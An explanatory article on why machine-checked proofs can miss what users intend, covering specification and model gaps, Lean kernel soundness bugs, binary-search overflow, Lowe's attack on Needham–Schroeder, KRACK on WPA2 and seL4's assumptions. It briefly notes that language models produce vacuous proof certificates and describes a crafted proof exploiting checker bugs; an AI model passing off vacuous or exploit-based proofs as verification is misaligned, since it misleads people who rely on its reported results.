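# Gaps between formal specifications and intended properties in verified software

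## What does a machine-checked proof say about a program?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program behaves as a written description requires. A proof covers every possible input, whereas a test runs the program on only one. In the strictest form of verification, a separate program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4), a C compiler (CompCert) and several cryptographic libraries this way. For decades the work involved kept the method rare. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the 2009 proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,700 lines of C. AI is changing that. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of verified tools for which AI agents wrote all the proofs and code.

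Verified software can fail its users even when the proof has no errors. The proof shows that the code satisfies a formal specification, assuming a mathematical model of the machine. The specification may not match what users want, and the real machine may behave differently from the model. The older FAQ of the seL4 project warns newcomers that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

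### A function that sorts

For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the *program* is the code, the *specification* is the formal statement of what the code must do, and the *intended property* is what people actually need from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification of a single function usually has two parts. The caller must ensure that the *precondition* holds when calling the function. The *postcondition* must hold when the function returns, provided the precondition held at the start.

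Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, write out the pair for sorting an array $a$. Their precondition is that the array starts at index 1 and has at least one element. Their postcondition is

$$\mathrm{sorted}(a)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{perm}(a,\ \mathrm{old}\ a).$$

Here $\mathrm{sorted}(a)$ means $a[i] \le a[i+1]$ for every neighbouring pair, and $\mathrm{perm}(a, \mathrm{old}\ a)$ means the array holds the same elements as before the call, each the same number of times.

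It is easy to write down only the first half. But a function that throws its input away and returns an empty list meets "the output is sorted", because an empty list has no neighbouring pair out of order. Arrays keep their length, so that trick fails for them, but University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide, has the equivalent: a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$. The result is in perfect order and the data is gone. A subtler version appears in F*'s *Case Study*, a quicksort tutorial for the proof-oriented language F*. There the output must be sorted and must have the same members as the input, and a function that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] passes. (The tutorial's writers know this, and call their specification "intentionally a bit weak".)

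Adding "and is a rearrangement of the input" excludes all of these. For plain integers, it also determines the output, since a list of integers has exactly one sorted rearrangement. A list of records can have several, because two invoices with the same date can come out in either order. Someone who has just sorted the invoices by customer name will expect those with the same date to stay in that order. This property is called *stability*, and it needs its own theorem. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) proves two properties of mergesort, correctness and stability.

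Even the integer version leaves much unspecified. A function that tries one rearrangement after another until it finds a sorted one meets the specification. Twenty different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rearrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. A function that fills 100 gigabytes of memory to sort ten numbers also meets it, as does one that sorts promptly and sends a copy of the list to a stranger. If the theorem has the form "whenever the function returns, the output is sorted", as many do, then a function that never returns meets the specification too.

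### The general form of the theorem

The theorem about a kernel or a compiler has the same shape as the theorem about the sort. Under assumptions $A$ and machine model $M$, every behaviour of program $P$ satisfies specification $S$:

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall b \in \mathrm{Beh}_M(P):\ b \in S.$$

The *model* $M$ is the mathematical description of the language, processor, devices and surroundings used in the proof, and $\mathrm{Beh}_M(P)$ is the set of behaviours that $P$ can have in $M$. $S$ is the set of acceptable behaviours. $A$ contains everything the provers assumed without proof, such as that callers respect the precondition or that a third-party comparison routine works. In the simplest model of sorting, a behaviour is a pair of lists, the input and the output. This pair does not include running time, memory use or network traffic, so no property of it could have excluded the 77-year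 sort or the one that leaks.

The theorem is valuable because it covers every behaviour of the program, which a finite proof can do by using an *invariant*. Kang and Kim (2026) describe this usual method in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. An invariant is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation. Insertion sort, for example, works from the left of the array and moves each new element leftwards, swapping it with its neighbour until it is no smaller than the element before it. The invariant is that the first $k$ elements are in order and the whole array is a rearrangement of the original. It holds at the start, when $k$ is 1 and nothing has moved. Each round raises $k$ by one and preserves the invariant, because swaps neither add nor remove elements and the new element stops in its proper place. When $k$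 reaches $n$, the invariant is the postcondition. This argument works for arrays of every length, without anyone having to run the code.

For a large system, the specification is a long document, and engineers build the proof in layers. *Refinement* is a proof that a higher-level description allows every behaviour of a lower-level program. For sorting, the top layer could be "return some sorted rearrangement", the middle layer insertion sort on mathematical lists, and the bottom layer C code that moves values in memory. Engineers can then often learn about the C code by reasoning about the short description at the top.

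An existing refinement proof can greatly reduce the work of proving a security property. Klein, Murray and colleagues report in *Provable Security* that proving integrity, a security property of seL4, took less than 10 person-months on top of the existing refinement proof. They estimate that it would have taken at least 25 person-years without it. They also note that refinement shows that the code follows the specification, but doesn't show whether the specification enforces any particular kind of security.

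Properties stated as preconditions, postconditions and invariants carry down from the top layer to the layers below, but secrecy may not. Suppose the top layer allows tied invoices to come out in any order. A lower layer can then satisfy the specification while ordering each tied pair according to a bit of a secret key, even though no key appears in the top layer's description. Anyone who knows this can read those bits from the sorted list. Klein and colleagues point out that many common versions of *noninterference* can hold for a specification and fail for a functionally correct implementation. Noninterference is the property that changing secret inputs changes nothing an observer can see in the model.

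### Where trouble can lie

Even if the theorem about the sorting function is true and its proof contains no mistakes, the user can still get an unwanted result. The cause will be in the specification, the model, or code that the theorem does not cover.

A *specification gap* is a difference between the specification and the intended property. The empty list, the lost duplicates and the shuffled invoices are all examples. In the extreme case, the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but rules out little or nothing. If the precondition requires a list that is empty and also has at least one element, no call can meet it, so every program satisfies the specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems, notes that a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the proof checker "while establishing nothing".

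A *model gap* is a difference between the model and the real machine or environment. For example, suppose a function compares $x$ with $y$ by checking the sign of $x - y$, and the proof uses mathematical integers, which have no largest member. The function is correct for those integers, but it can fail on hardware whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps round when a result is too large. If $x = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000$ and $y = -2{,}000{,}000{,}000$, the true difference is 4,000,000,000, but the hardware produces $-294{,}967{,}296$, so the function treats $x$ as the smaller number. A more careful model would have caught this error, and serious projects do model machine arithmetic. Other gaps involve the physics of the hardware. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of RowHammer, an attack in which rapid access to one row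 of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. Hardly any model of a program's memory represents the physical arrangement of these rows.

The remaining problems come from code outside the *verification boundary*, the line between code that the proof covers and code that people trust without a proof. If the routine that reads the file drops its last line, the sorting function will correctly sort an incomplete list. If a caller passes an empty array to the version with the precondition above, the theorem does not apply to that call. Unless somebody has verified the compiler, the machine code that runs may behave differently from the source code that the proof covers.

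*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents proofs that cryptographic code written in Rust computes what the published standards prescribe and never halts with an internal error. According to the paper, the proofs rely on the Rust compiler, on callers meeting the preconditions, on the project's own formal description of parts of Rust's standard library, and on its transcription of processor instructions from the vendors' manuals. The proofs do not cover leaks through timing and similar effects. The paper leaves reviewers to ask whether the specification is right, whether it covers the right properties, and what the proof assumes.

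The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be right for the theorem to hold of the running system: the proof checker, the model and the unverified code. The *SoK* survey also includes the theorem statements, and stresses that this base differs between projects, so two systems labelled "verified" can rest on very different assumptions. Kang and Kim identify four conditions that the proof depends on but does not establish: the checker must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the model must match the deployed system. In pure mathematics, people can usually leave such conditions in the background, but Kang and Kim argue that people working on security cannot do this with the match between model and system, because an adversary will test it on the real machine.

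The borders between these kinds of gap can move. Verifying the compiler, for example, turns it from something the proof assumes into something the proof covers. Running time falls under two kinds at once, because the sorting specification has no clause about it and the model, which treats behaviours as pairs of lists, has no clock to express one. Closing this gap requires adding time to the model first, and then a clause about running time to the specification.

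### Can the checker be wrong?

People write these proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq. Most proof assistants are built around a small program, the *kernel*, which alone can declare a statement to be a theorem. The search procedures and language models around it only propose steps, and the kernel checks each step against a short fixed list of rules. However an invalid proof was produced, it can pass only by triggering a bug in the kernel, and the kernel has little code in which a bug could occur. Mark Adams, who wrote the proof checker HOL Zero, put most kernels of this family at a few thousand lines in 2012, and one at about 500. Every proof that anyone runs also exercises that same code. For these reasons, Kleppmann judged in December 2025 that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a small checker.

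Events in 2026 weakened that judgement. A *soundness bug* is a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement, and a single one is enough to make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaborative formalization in Lean, had described such bugs as rare but not unknown. On 22 July the release notes of Lean (2026) announced the repair of one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, also accepted it because of a second, unrelated bug. According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*,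 the proof contained a part that Lean's kernel never inspected and that was built so that the old nanoda would accept it. In September Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, all found by a researcher at OpenAI using internal models.

These bugs are unlikely to affect anyone who writes proofs in good faith. According to the same notes, the September bugs need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. The Collatz bug could be triggered only by passing definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the fault. The remedies are also fairly routine. The Lean (2026) notice of 28 July advises anyone who may face malicious proofs to use an up-to-date independent checker as well. However, a separate checker can share the kernel's flaws if it reuses the kernel's code.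 Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw because that part of it was ported from the official code.

The size of the trusted code also matters. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that soundness bugs entered Lean 4 while developers were extending the kernel for speed. Many verification tools trust large automatic solvers, whose answers no kernel re-checks. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including the widely used Z3, and in three proof checkers.

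seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists assumptions about hardware and unverified code, then adds that the logic must be consistent and that the prover must have checked this particular proof correctly. It advises readers who worry about the proof to worry about the first group, whose entries "are much more likely to cause problems". Lawrence Paulson's long experience with the Isabelle prover, which he created, supports this advice. When Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list in January 2012 how far one could trust the system, Paulson replied that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of ...", but never one spoilt by a soundness bug.

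Adams replied the same day that this might not last, since contractors under commercial pressure would one day exploit such bugs on purpose. The bugs of 2026 make his point look stronger, but the seL4 ordering still holds. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report, and anyone can recheck an old proof with the corrected kernel or a different one. But no kernel can detect that someone who specified only "sorted" output also wanted to keep the duplicates.

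## How can the specification be wrong when the proof is right?

A specification can omit something users need, or state it wrongly. It can also be vacuous, or rest on assumptions that contradict each other. A proof checker will accept a valid proof in all of these cases.

Let $W$ be the set of behaviours that users would accept and $S$, as before, the set that the specification allows. Users are safe if $S \subseteq W$, meaning that they would accept every behaviour the specification allows. But usually nobody has written $W$ down, so no tool can check this.

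### Four kinds of failure

An omission makes $S$ too large. For example, every clause in the sorting specification was correct, but it left out "and is a rearrangement of the input". Omissions are especially easy to make when a program runs several threads at once. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) list some of the choices that come before any proof about a queue shared by threads, such as whether the property is memory safety or first-in-first-out order, and whether memory allocation can fail. A proof of memory safety can be sound even if the queue returns its items in the wrong order.

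A misstatement is a clause that is present but wrong. Suppose someone requires $a[i] \le a[i+1]$ for $i$ from 1 to $n-2$, when the upper limit should be $n-1$. A function that sorts everything except the last element now passes. A correct sort also passes, so people who verify one don't notice the mistake. If they write $<$ instead of $\le$, no rearrangement of a list with duplicates can satisfy the clause, so the proof fails and they find the mistake. Attempting the proof therefore tends to expose specifications that are too strong, and the errors that remain mostly make the specification too weak.

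Vacuity often arises because "if $p$ then $q$" is true whenever $p$ is false, regardless of $q$. For example, "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve is shut" is true of a model in which the alarm never sounds. Tolmach and Klaus mention this case, in which an invariant holds because the program never reaches the relevant state, along with weak postconditions and hypotheses that nothing satisfies. Language models now also produce such vacuous certificates.

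Contradictory assumptions are worse because, like the soundness bugs in Lean, they make every statement provable. Suppose the assumptions include both $p$ and $\neg p$ (not $p$). Since $p$ is true, "$p$ or $q$" is true for any $q$. But $\neg p$ rules out $p$, so $q$ must be true. The same argument proves "this program is correct" and "this program is incorrect", since $q$ can be either statement.

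Tolmach and Klaus give a small example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The system received a deliberately false step: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. In the translation, $x$ became a natural number:

$$x \in \mathbb{N},\quad 3^x = 5 \;\Rightarrow\; 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The natural powers of three are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no such $x$ exists. Because the hypothesis contradicts ordinary arithmetic, Lean will accept a proof of the false step, and it would also accept 52.

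In this example the bad hypothesis is part of the theorem, where a reader can see it. An *axiom*, a statement that a project declares true without proof, may be in a different file, and a false one can undermine every theorem that relies on it, as happened in a verified signature library. One defence is to produce a concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions together, which shows that they don't contradict each other. The assumptions may still be false of the machine or network where the program will run, as they were in the next three cases.

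### Binary search on a very large array

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating on the rest. The computer scientist Jon Bentley discussed writing it correctly in his December 1983 *Communications of the ACM* column on correct programs. In his book *Programming Pearls*, he proved a version correct and then tested it.

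The invariant is that the value, if it is in the array at all, lies between the positions $low$ and $high$. Each round compares the value with the element at position $mid$ and moves either $low$ or $high$ just past it. Because the array is sorted, the discarded part cannot contain the value. The range also gets smaller each time, so the search ends. All of this depends on $mid$ lying between $low$ and $high$. The program computes it as

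$$mid = \left\lfloor \frac{low + high}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

and the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, always does lie between them.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained why this fails on a computer. He had written the binary search in Java's standard library, which had the same fault. A Java `int` has 32 bits, and its largest value is $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. Take an array of 1.5 billion elements, with positions 0 to 1,499,999,999, and search for a value near the end. The first midpoint is 749,999,999. The value is further right, so $low$ becomes 750,000,000. The next sum is

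$$750{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}499{,}999{,}999 = 2{,}249{,}999{,}999,$$

which is too big. The hardware wraps it round to $-2{,}044{,}967{,}297$, and halving gives a midpoint of $-1{,}022{,}483{,}648$. No array has a position with that number. Java stops with an error at this point, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

The error was in the model $M$, whose integers were again unbounded, and the postcondition was correct. The error could also be described as a missing assumption in $A$. If $A$ included "the array has fewer than a billion elements", the theorem would hold on the real machine, and callers would be responsible for the limit. *A survey of binary search* reports numerous discussions, after Bloch's post, of whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type. I don't think logic settles this, since changing either one makes the theorem true of the machine.

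A careful reader could have spotted the fault, since every Java programmer learns that an `int` can overflow. Yet by Bloch's account it went unnoticed in Bentley's book for two decades, and in the Java library for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. Bloch had sat in Bentley's class while Bentley analyzed students' binary searches. Testing was little help, because the fault appears only with roughly a billion elements or more, and nobody in the 1980s had arrays that large. The unwritten assumption was true in practice when Bentley relied on it, but became false as memory grew.

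Computing the midpoint as $low + (high - low)/2$ avoids the overflow, because neither the difference nor the final sum can exceed $high$. In the example, this gives the correct midpoint, 1,124,999,999. Bloch replaced his first fix for C and C++ in February 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that it added two signed numbers and that the C standard leaves the result undefined if such a sum overflows.

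### The Needham–Schroeder protocol and a dishonest participant

An authentication protocol is an exchange of messages by which two parties on a network convince each other of their identities. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed one based on public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Alice and Bob each also invent a *nonce*, a random number for use in one run only. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server. The other three are

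$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice} \to \text{Bob}&: \{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_B}\\
\text{Bob} \to \text{Alice}&: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}\\
\text{Alice} \to \text{Bob}&: \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}$$

where $\{\ldots\}_{K_B}$ means "encrypted with Bob's public key". Only Bob could have read $N_A$ in the first message, so when it comes back Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob reasons in the same way about $N_B$.

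Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could alter, copy and replay messages anywhere on the network, and send false ones. They also warned that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors", and encouraged others to develop ways to verify these protocols.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) offered one answer, now called BAN logic. The analyst lists what each party believes at the start, rewrites each message as a formula, and applies rules to derive new beliefs. Under one rule, if Alice believes that only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives a statement with that secret, she may conclude that Bob made the statement. Another rule lets her conclude that he still believes it, provided she knows it is recent.

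For the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the starting assumptions include that Alice believes $N_A$ is a secret between her and Bob, and that Bob believes the same of $N_B$. The derivation ends with each party believing that the other accepts a shared secret. Burrows and colleagues found one weakness, which is that neither party can tell whether the server's message with the other's public key is recent or a replay. They suggested adding timestamps.

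Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found something much worse. He let the intruder, here Mallory, be an ordinary user of the network, with a key of his own and other users willing to talk to him. The attack runs as follows:

1. Alice opens a session with Mallory and sends him $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_M}$.
2. Mallory decrypts this and sends Bob $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_B}$, which looks like a request from Alice.
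3. Bob answers with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. Mallory intercepts the answer but cannot read it.
4. Mallory forwards it unchanged to Alice. It has exactly the form that she expects from Mallory.
5. Alice decrypts it and returns the second nonce to Mallory as $\{N_B\}_{K_M}$.
6. Mallory decrypts that and sends Bob $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

Bob now believes he has a session with Alice. Alice did the one decryption Mallory could not do himself, so he did not need to break any encryption. Mallory also knows both nonces, which the protocol's designers had suggested using to authenticate later messages. Lowe observed that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can pose as Alice and ask it to transfer £1000 to Mallory's account.

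The failure was in the assumptions $A$. Bob's reasoning starts from the belief that $N_B$ is a secret between him and Alice, but in step 5 Alice follows the protocol and gives it to Mallory. The conclusion is also false, because Alice thinks she shares $N_A$ with Mallory and doesn't know that Bob is involved.

A careful reader could easily have found the assumption, because Burrows and colleagues state in their report's introduction that there is "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (a principal is a participant). It was harder to see that this assumption concealed an attack, though they came remarkably close. In the report's next section, they analyse another protocol, from the X.509 standard, and describe an intruder who gets Alice to open a session with him, passes her Bob's nonce, and uses her signed reply to convince Bob that an old message from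 her is recent. They suggest fixing this by putting Bob's name in the last message. Although Needham had co-designed the 1978 protocol and co-written this report, another six years passed before Lowe published the attack.

Lowe's repair is also to add a name. Bob's reply becomes $\{\text{Bob}, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, so when Mallory forwards it, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's and stops. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that this was enough. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he included a dishonest user in the model, and FDR, an automatic refinement checker, found the attack. He then used FDR to show that the repaired protocol is secure for a small system, and proved that the result extends to systems of any size.

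### WPA2 and the key that devices installed twice

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point carry out a *four-way handshake*, described in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020). Both sides already share a master key, which may come from the Wi-Fi password. They exchange nonces in the first two messages, and each side computes a fresh session key from the master key and the two nonces. When the third message arrives, the laptop *installs* the session key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it, and confirms this with the fourth message.

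Installing a key also sets a packet counter to zero. The counter supplies a new nonce for each packet, and the encryption depends on never using the same nonce twice with the same key. In simplified form, the sender combines a packet $p$ with a stream of bits $k$ that depends only on the key and the nonce, giving $c = p \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If two packets use the same stream, it cancels out:

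$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a way to force such a repetition, the *key reinstallation attack* or KRACK. The attacker sits between the laptop and the access point and blocks the fourth message. The access point receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the standard requires. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so the next packets reuse old nonces. The attacker can decrypt and replay traffic, and with some of WPA2's ciphers can also forge it.

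Before the KRACK attack on WPA2, *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) had proved that the WPA2 handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the session key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), a set of conference slides, noted that the encryption protocol had a proof too. KRACK contradicts neither result. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. But the encryption is secure only if nonces do not repeat, and the handshake proof did not establish that they wouldn't.

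The specification $S$ omitted the requirement that reinstalling a key must never reset its counter, and the model $M$ left out the events needed to express it. Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 work, each enough by itself to hide the attack. It did not explicitly model the properties of the encryption. It modelled each protocol as a fixed sequence of messages, without the branches in the standard that allow a counter to reset. The only counter it included was for the group key, which protects broadcasts, with an invariant that this counter always increases. Devices that follow the standard can violate that invariant, so the proof included a wrong requirement as well as omitting others.

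A careful reader might have noticed that the secrecy theorem has no clause about installation, so it doesn't cover what happens when a key is installed twice. But the standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and according to the abstract of the 2005 paper by He and colleagues, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". That may well be true of the properties they proved, but because resending a lost message is a way of recovering from failure, a reader could easily take it to mean that retransmission was safe in general. Vanhoef eventually found the problem while reading OpenBSD's code for the handshake, when he noticed the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

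Part of the problem is that people habitually call a whole system "proved secure". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should speak of "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead of formally verified software. For WPA2, the properties would have been "secrecy of the session key and authentication in the handshake", and readers might at least have asked whether the proof also covered the packets.

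The repair took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same two researchers got around both. Cremers and colleagues point out that only informal arguments had suggested the first countermeasures would work.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model with retransmissions, key renewal and the sleep mode that some of the later attacks used. They modelled the encryption so that an attacker learns the key if a nonce repeats. KRACK works in the unpatched model. After adding two of Vanhoef and Piessens's patches, they proved key secrecy and authentication, mostly automatically, in about two hours of computing. One patch forbids a device from resetting the nonce of a key it is using. The other makes the device delete the group key before going to sleep.

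This proof also has limits, which Cremers and colleagues list. It does not cover side channels, the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, or manufacturers' mistakes, such as the Kr00k flaw, which made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. Cremers and colleagues also neither found nor ruled out an attack that could still make a laptop reinstall a group key, which could let old broadcast messages through again. Such an attack would not violate any of the properties they proved.

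## What does the seL4 proof cover, and what does it assume?

Cremers and colleagues listed what their Wi-Fi proof left out. The seL4 project publishes a similar list for its operating-system kernel, and the kernel has been in use long enough for people to see which items cause trouble.

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small program that runs with full control of the processor and leaves most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs. It manages threads, memory protection, messages between programs and interrupts from devices. A program can use something only if it holds a *capability* for it, which names one object and the rights the holder has over it. A thread without a capability for another thread cannot stop it or read its registers. The kernel stores all capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them. This lets people run software they don't trust, even a whole copy of Linux,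 next to software they depend on.

### From security properties to machine code

The proof has several layers. The security properties are at the top. Below them is the *abstract specification*, which describes what each system call does. Below that is the C code, and the machine code is at the bottom. In 2013, the abstract specification was 4,970 lines of Isabelle and the C code was 8,830 lines.

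A refinement proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, for every starting state and every sequence of system calls, interrupts and ordinary program steps. This property, called *functional correctness*, excludes buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and other common faults, because the specification allows no such behaviour. The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for an unproved step. They then proved security properties of the specification, which also hold for the C code because of the refinement proof.

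An automatic tool checks the compiled machine code against the C source, so users need not trust the compiler. The check relies on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the project says provide less assurance than Isabelle. It exists for 32-bit Arm, and *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced it for 64-bit RISC-V. The project lists no such check for 64-bit Arm or Intel, where users still have to trust the compiler.

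### Integrity and confidentiality

Both security theorems start from a policy that specifies the authority each part of the system has over the others. If part $S_2$ may only read from part $S_1$, then by the *integrity* theorem nothing in $S_1$ changes while $S_2$ runs, whatever system calls $S_2$ makes. A companion theorem shows that no part can gain authority beyond the policy, so integrity holds over runs of any length.

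Confidentiality is harder to state, because it compares two runs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, published the theorem in 2013. It divides the system into *partitions*. Take two reachable states $s$ and $t$ that agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that the policy allows to influence partition $p$ within $n$ steps, including $p$ itself. They may differ anywhere else, for example in a key held by another partition. Let $s_n$ and $t_n$ be any states reached from them after $n$ steps. Then

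$$s \approx t \ \Rightarrow\ s_n \sim_p t_n,$$

where $\approx$ is the agreement just described and $\sim_p$ means that everything $p$ can observe is the same. Since $p$ observes the same things whatever the key is, it learns nothing about the key.

This property is a form of noninterference. A correct implementation can violate it when the specification leaves a choice open, as with the invoices whose order leaked a key. The seL4 specification left several such choices open. The C code made them using data that the specification didn't mention, and programs could see the result. Murray and colleagues found these cases because the security proof failed on them. They made the specification more detailed until no open choice was visible to programs, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

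### Restrictions in the 2013 theorem

The theorem applies to a single-core machine on which devices do not access memory directly and all interrupts except the timer are off. The other interrupts must be off because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so device drivers have to poll their devices instead. Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that is not treated as secret, so code in one partition can learn that other partitions exist and when they run, but not what they contain.

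Channels between partitions must also stay as they were at the start, because deleting capabilities can leak information. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability for it. If two partitions hold capabilities for the same object, one can delete its own and observe whether the object was destroyed, which reveals whether the other partition still had a capability. The other partition can therefore send a bit by keeping or deleting its capability. The theorem rules this out by assuming that whoever sets up the system puts a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

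Until 2026, developers had to compile one fixed schedule into the kernel for the life of the system. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to load new schedules while the system runs. A system can now give virtual machines long time slices while they start and shorter ones afterwards.

### The assumptions, and what happens when they fail

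**Boot code.** The proof assumes that about 1,200 lines of boot code establish the kernel's invariants before it starts. If that code broke them by listing part of the kernel's own memory as free, the first program to run could obtain a capability for that memory and overwrite the kernel. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to a detailed executable specification.

The proof assumes that about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct. This code handles entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware, and a mistake in it could give one thread another thread's registers. The proof also assumes that the kernel switches between threads correctly, but the July release notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) describe a fault in that switching. When a guest operating system requests an address translation, the processor puts the result in the register PAR_EL1.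 The kernel did not keep separate copies of this register for different guests, so with the right timing one guest could overwrite another's result before the other had read it. The notes rate this as a medium-severity breach of integrity, and it affected verified configurations. Proofcraft had finished the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in 2025, and the theorem was still true of the model, because switching works correctly in the model.

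The proof assumes that the kernel manages the processor's cache and *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB) correctly, and that cache and TLB operations have no effect on the kernel's own behaviour. The cache holds copies of recently used data, and the TLB holds recently used address translations. When the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program, it must also remove the old translation from the TLB. Otherwise the program could go on reading the page after the kernel had given it to another program.

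The same July release fixed a critical fault in cache maintenance. By mapping and unmapping memory in a certain order, a thread could obtain a capability for a page that was no longer mapped. If it then requested cache maintenance on that page, the kernel faulted and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had this fault on 32-bit Arm processors with the hypervisor extensions off. That includes the verified configuration for the Sabre Lite board, which has the longest list of proved properties of any seL4 configuration. The proof could not have found the fault, because in the model a cache operation cannot crash the kernel. In practice fewer systems were exposed, because those built with the project's two standard toolkits, Microkit and CAmkES, don't give their components the capabilities that the attack needs.

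The seL4 proof assumes that devices using *direct memory access* (DMA) are absent or well behaved. These devices, which include many disk controllers and network cards, write to memory without going through the processor's memory protection. In December 2015, a user pointed out on the project's mailing list that a driver could apparently give a disk controller any physical address and have it write the disk's contents there. Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the verification, replied that seL4 does not enforce the absence of DMA and in general cannot, so people have to check the assumption for each system.

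Klein recommended an *IOMMU*, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. But according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes IOMMUs into account, so the proof does not cover the protection an IOMMU adds.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the model predicts. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can break this assumption, and so can the processor's design. In 2018, seL4 had to add defences on Intel processors against Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time (seL4, 2018).

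The model can also omit part of the processor. In a 2013 paper, Murray and colleagues warned that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching partitions, the proof might still hold even though secrets could leak through those registers. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that within a month of that passage being written, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the platform the proof covered. ARMv6 has a pair of instructions for updating shared memory safely. One makes a reservation, and the other stores a value only if the reservation still stands. The kernel did not clear the reservation when it switched threads, so one thread could leave a reservation or not, and the next could detect which by attempting such a store. The model did not include this feature because the kernel never used it. The team then used a detailed model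 of the Arm instruction set to determine by proof whether anything else needed clearing.

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The project acknowledges that this is false because the model leaves out timing.

### Why virtual memory has less assurance

Programs use *virtual addresses*, which the hardware translates into physical ones using page tables. The kernel maintains these tables, and the team fully verified how it uses them to separate programs from each other and from the kernel.

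The kernel's own reads and writes go through the same translation, so if the kernel changed an entry it was relying on, one of its variables could in effect move to another place halfway through a function. The C model assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the team worked out what conditions the kernel must meet for it to hold, and proved that the kernel meets them.

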